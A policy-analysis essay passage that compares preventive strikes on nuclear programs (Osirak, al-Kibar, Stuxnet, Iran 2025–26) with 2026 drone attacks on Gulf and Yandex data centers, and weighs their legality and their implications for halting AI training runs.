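On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli jets destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor in less than two minutes. Aviam Sela, an Israeli officer who flew above the attacking jets, put the direct cost at about $10 million, according to iHLS's *Destroying the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*. By 1990 Israel had spent another $90 million protecting its own facilities against retaliation. Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress.

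Supporters of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor credit it with keeping nuclear weapons out of Saddam Hussein's hands. In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said it had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that it delayed the program much.

His first reason is that the reactor was poor at making plutonium. Israel estimated that it could produce 8 kilograms a year, France 4, Iraq 2 and the CIA about 1. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so the reactor would have taken seven or eight months to make enough for one bomb by Israel's estimate and five years by the CIA's. These estimates assume that nobody interfered, but French technicians worked at the reactor continuously and international inspectors visited regularly. Making enough plutonium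 for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France could also have stopped the project by withholding fuel.

The raid also made Saddam more determined. He had imprisoned Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, in 1979. Three months after the attack, he brought Jafar back to work on a secret program, which Jafar eventually ran. According to Reiter, Iraq's effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors would confirm the destruction of Osirak while it secretly built other facilities. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse these facilities.

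The analyst Jeremy Tamsett makes the best case for the raid. He argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter replies that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. Iraqi scientists also had not figured out how to build a working weapon from either material.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical path but also triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. An article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife College quotes her description of Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized". Reiter dates Iraq's intentions earlier, since Saddam had ordered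 his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. That order did not by itself amount to a program, and both scholars agree that the effort became much more serious after the raid.

The raid probably did more harm than good. It destroyed a reactor that would have been hard to misuse under inspection, and the Iraqis replaced it with a much larger program that nobody was inspecting. Some doubt remains, because Saddam might have expelled the French and the inspectors during a crisis. The program ended only after Iraq lost a war in 1991 and had to admit inspectors with far greater powers.

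### Syria, 2007

Israel's bombing of a reactor at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, looks more successful. Syria was building the reactor with North Korean help and had not yet switched it on. After the strike, Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide the evidence from inspectors. There is no public sign that it rebuilt the reactor.

The strike also did little diplomatic damage. President Bush had refused Israel's request that the United States bomb the site. He thought the mission would be easy but expected severe "blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned Israel when it bombed the site. Israel's silence probably helped. It did not officially admit the attack until 2018, so the Syrian government could avoid retaliating without losing face.

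*The Begin Doctrine*, a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that the raids on Iraq and Syria delayed both nuclear programs for longer than the technical damage alone would explain. This is plausible for Syria, though the civil war that began in 2011 would probably have disrupted its program anyway. The war also strengthens the case for the raid in one way, because the extremist group Islamic State later controlled much of the province where the raid took place.

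In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the country's nuclear program is. A country that has barely begun may decide that starting again is too expensive. One that has mastered the whole process from uranium ore to bomb material can rebuild quickly, and an attack may persuade its leaders that they need a weapon. Attacks on countries in between have mixed results. Syria fits the first group well, but Iraq was also in that group in 1981 and responded by trying harder. She accepts that a country's other enemies and fears also matter. Iraq in 1981 was at war with Iran and had oil money to spend.

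### The Stuxnet cyberattack

Supporters of deterrence by sabotage offer Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, as a model. The United States and Israel probably built it, though neither has officially said so. It changed the speed of uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, roughly a tenth of those installed.

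Officials in the Obama administration estimated that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Skeptics pointed out that Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept growing, which suggests a much shorter delay. Even if the delay was short, Stuxnet did less harm than an air raid would have, since it killed nobody and did not start a war. But the software spread to tens of thousands of computers outside the plant, where researchers found it and explained publicly how it worked, so the attackers could not use the same method again.

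Stuxnet worked against uranium enrichment, which Iran had to keep running for years. Covert interference with a single AI training run would have to succeed within a few months, while engineers constantly monitored the system for faults.

### Iran since June 2025

Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted in 2012 that bombing Iran's nuclear facilities would work, because they were spread over several sites, some were probably still secret, and Iran's own engineers could rebuild them fairly quickly. They also thought an attack was less likely than the news suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. In 2024 the two countries fired missiles at each other's territory. The attack on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 fits their finding that states are more likely to attack the nuclear programs of countries they have already fought.

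Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before a planned round of talks between Iran and the United States. American bombers joined on 22 June. The 12-day war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, by its government's count, and about 30 in Israel. Officials and analysts soon gave very different accounts of what the strikes had achieved.

| Who made the assessment | Effect on Iran's program |
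|---|---|
| President Trump | "Obliterated" the enrichment sites |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Delay of many years |
| The Pentagon, in July 2025 | Delay of one to two years, probably closer to two |
| A leaked early US intelligence report | Delay of a few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Some enrichment could resume within months |
| Institute for Science and International Security, an independent group | Enrichment program effectively destroyed, but some enriched uranium remained |

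The assessments conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Rebuilding Iran's large plants would take years, but making a few bombs from uranium it had already enriched might need only a small hidden plant. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began. This uranium was enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, by the agency's yardstick of about 42 kilograms per bomb.

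Nobody outside Iran now knows where Iran's uranium is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time. But by 19 November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and in the previous three months they had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

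Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan.

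Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling inspectors. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports that Iran's IAEA envoy, Reza Najafi, said the accusation blames the victim and reverses cause and effect. Iran bears much of the responsibility, because it could let the inspectors in and has chosen not to. But an attacker should expect a country that fears more bombing to avoid showing outsiders what survived.

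Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that a new war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought further attacks on nuclear facilities. The June ceasefire had lasted only eight months. The new war began with attacks on Iran's armed forces and senior leaders, so its aims were wider and it does not prove that the first strikes failed. Still, it suggests that a government which relies on bombing to hold back a determined opponent may have to bomb again, with greater losses. Without inspections, nobody can reliably estimate how long the strikes have delayed Iran's nuclear program in total.

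Some Israeli analysts take a more favorable view. The BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) says that Israel incapacitated all three programs. That claim is fair for Syria, doubtful for Iraq, and premature for Iran.

The American strategist Matthew Kroenig argues that the attack on Iran will also deter other countries from seeking nuclear weapons. The Hill's *Trump’s bombs won’t solve the nuclear proliferation problem* disagrees. Kroenig may be right about weak countries whose programs have barely begun. But other governments will have noticed that the United States bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, and has never bombed North Korea, which has them.

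### Iranian attacks on data centers in the Gulf

Iran responded to the 2026 war partly by attacking data centers. Before dawn on 1 March, its drones struck two in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says this was the first documented military operation to deliberately target commercial data centers. Iran also hit a third center, in Bahrain, but Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* says it is less clear that this strike was intentional. About a month later, further attacks hit an Amazon site in Bahrain and an Oracle site in Dubai.

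Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) describes how the March strikes started fires and disabled banking apps across the region. The strikes also cut power to the equipment, and water from the fire suppression systems damaged more of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored at two of the sites and nowhere else. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

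The attacks destroyed a lot of equipment but interrupted most customers' work only temporarily. Customers without backups elsewhere suffered much worse losses.

Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* (June 2026) explains why an attacker might still choose such targets. A data center is large, expensive and impossible to move. It depends on local power, water and network cables, which an attacker can also hit. Damage to one building disrupts every organization that uses it. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, who teach at the US Naval War College, argue in the article that Iran wanted to punish important American companies and the Gulf organizations that relied on them, and to threaten more attacks if it did not get its way. Iran later named eighteen large technology companies as legitimate targets.

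None of these aims required Iran to stop anyone from developing AI. Iran could succeed by causing pain and fear, which a few drones could do. It would be much harder for a government to prevent a superintelligence.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centers on a larger scale later in the year. According to the Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026), the Russian attacks came first, and Ukraine called its own strikes a response. Much less information is available about the Ukrainian centers that Russia hit than about the Russian centers that Ukraine hit.

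Ukrainian drones hit three data centers owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in October 2026. They struck Sasovo on the 8th, Kaluga on the 9th and a site in the Vladimir region on the 11th. Yandex runs a search engine, maps, taxis, payments and a cloud service that many other businesses use. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) says the company had six data centers in total. Sasovo and Vladimir stopped operating, and Kaluga lost several sections completely.

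Yandex coped fairly well with the first strike. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the company's network connectivity fell to about 70% of normal and that it moved work to its other sites. No injuries were reported. The next two strikes damaged some of its remaining sites, and the disruption became much worse. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes major interruptions to daily life in Russia, and people abroad also lost services.

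The most popular services started to return within days. According to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026), Yandex said on 11 October that it was restoring access to search, maps, taxis and mail, though some functions were still missing. It gave no date for restoring customers' access to money held in its payment service. Repairing the buildings will take much longer. A full recovery is expected to take months, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* and RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*.

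The strikes may also have slowed Russian AI development, although that was not Ukraine's stated purpose. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Connor Martin writes that the centers housed Yandex's three supercomputers. The supercomputers run on American Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace because of export controls. Ukraine then hit another data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Martin expects almost no effect on the global AI race, because Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

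This is the closest anyone has come to testing an attack on a country's AI hardware. It suggests that bombing does the most damage when the target cannot buy new chips, so export controls and air strikes would reinforce each other. The United States and China are much harder to cut off, because American companies design most of the leading chips and China is developing its own supply.

### When the law allows an attack on a data center

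The laws of war have separate rules for starting a war and for choosing targets during it. Even a state fighting in lawful self-defense may not attack civilian property. Under Article 52 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a target must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but governments widely accept this test as customary law.

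A data center that processes targeting information for an army probably passes the test, even if most of its customers are civilians, while one that serves only banks and shops fails. According to Defense.info, a commentary site, companies take a risk when they put military and commercial work in the same building.

Responsible Statecraft's article argues that this is how the Gulf sites became targets. It cites reports that the American military used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. This shows that AWS as a company helped the war effort, but the legal test applies to the particular building, and there the reports don't show that the buildings Iran hit did any of that work. Punishing American companies would not count as a military advantage either. Retaliation would not be enough to justify Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, since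 the protocol also forbids reprisals against civilian property. Those strikes would be lawful only if the sites were helping Russia to fight.

An attacker must also not strike if it expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is hard to judge for a data center, because a strike may kill nobody and still leave millions of people unable to pay for food or call a taxi. Lawyers disagree about how much of this legally counts as harm, and about whether civilian data is itself a protected object. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) examines what defenders owe their own people, and points out that peacetime decisions about where to build data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians in a war.

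Fuhrmann says that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks on nuclear plants. This extra protection, in Article 56, covers power stations like Bushehr, where an attack could release dangerous radiation, but not enrichment plants. The protocol has no equivalent for data centers.

These rules also complicate the proposal to bomb rogue data centers. A company training a commercial model contributes nothing to military action, so its data center would ordinarily be civilian property, however dangerous the model might be. The attackers could argue that the model would become a weapon, but that argument, which might work against an army's own project, would be weak if the danger was an accident. Even with the Security Council's authorization to use force, the attackers would still need a legal reason to treat the building as a military target.

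### From a cloud service to a training run

The 2026 strikes show that drones can disable large data centers for months. They show much less about how long a strike would delay a leading AI project, because the centers hit in the Gulf and Russia mostly provided everyday services, and none was known to be training one of the world's most advanced models.

A developer normally saves copies of a model while training it, so the delay a strike causes depends on what other computers the developer has. Suppose a run needs 90 days and a strike destroys the cluster on day 60. If the developer has a recent copy stored elsewhere and a spare cluster of equal size, it loses a few days. If the spare is a third as large, the remaining 30 days of work will take 90, and the project finishes two months late. With no spare, the developer must rebuild, which could take a year or two. An attacker who wanted a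 long delay would have to destroy most of the developer's large clusters at about the same time, and perhaps those of other companies that could rent it computers.

Syria had one reactor, while Iran had many sites. The leading American AI companies are more like Iran because they also have many sites. They can also send a copy of a model across the world in minutes, whereas enriched uranium has to be moved by truck.

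New data centers are getting larger. Vogt and Kollars describe plans for an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and a 9-gigawatt power station for another campus in Utah. They warn that such sites concentrate enormous economic and military value in a few fixed locations. If the largest training runs come to need a whole campus, destroying one would cause a longer delay than it would today. Vogt and Kollars think the sites' location inside the United States and China gives them some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks.

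Russia, which has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, did not use nuclear weapons when Ukrainian drones hit three of its most important data centers. This modestly supports Yudkowsky's view that a nuclear power might not answer a conventional strike on a data center with nuclear weapons. But Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for more than four years, and Russia had grown used to attacks on its territory. It also had little reason to think that losing Yandex's computers threatened its survival. No state has attacked a nuclear-armed great power to stop an AI project. An American strike on a Chinese project, or the reverse, would start a war, and the target might be the project on which the country's leaders thought its future depended.

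Potential targets are also learning from these attacks, as Iraq and Iran did from Osirak. Martin notes that the planned Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, which Iran has threatened by name, is reportedly under review. If others disperse or hide their chips, future strikes will be less effective and inspectors will find the chips harder to locate.
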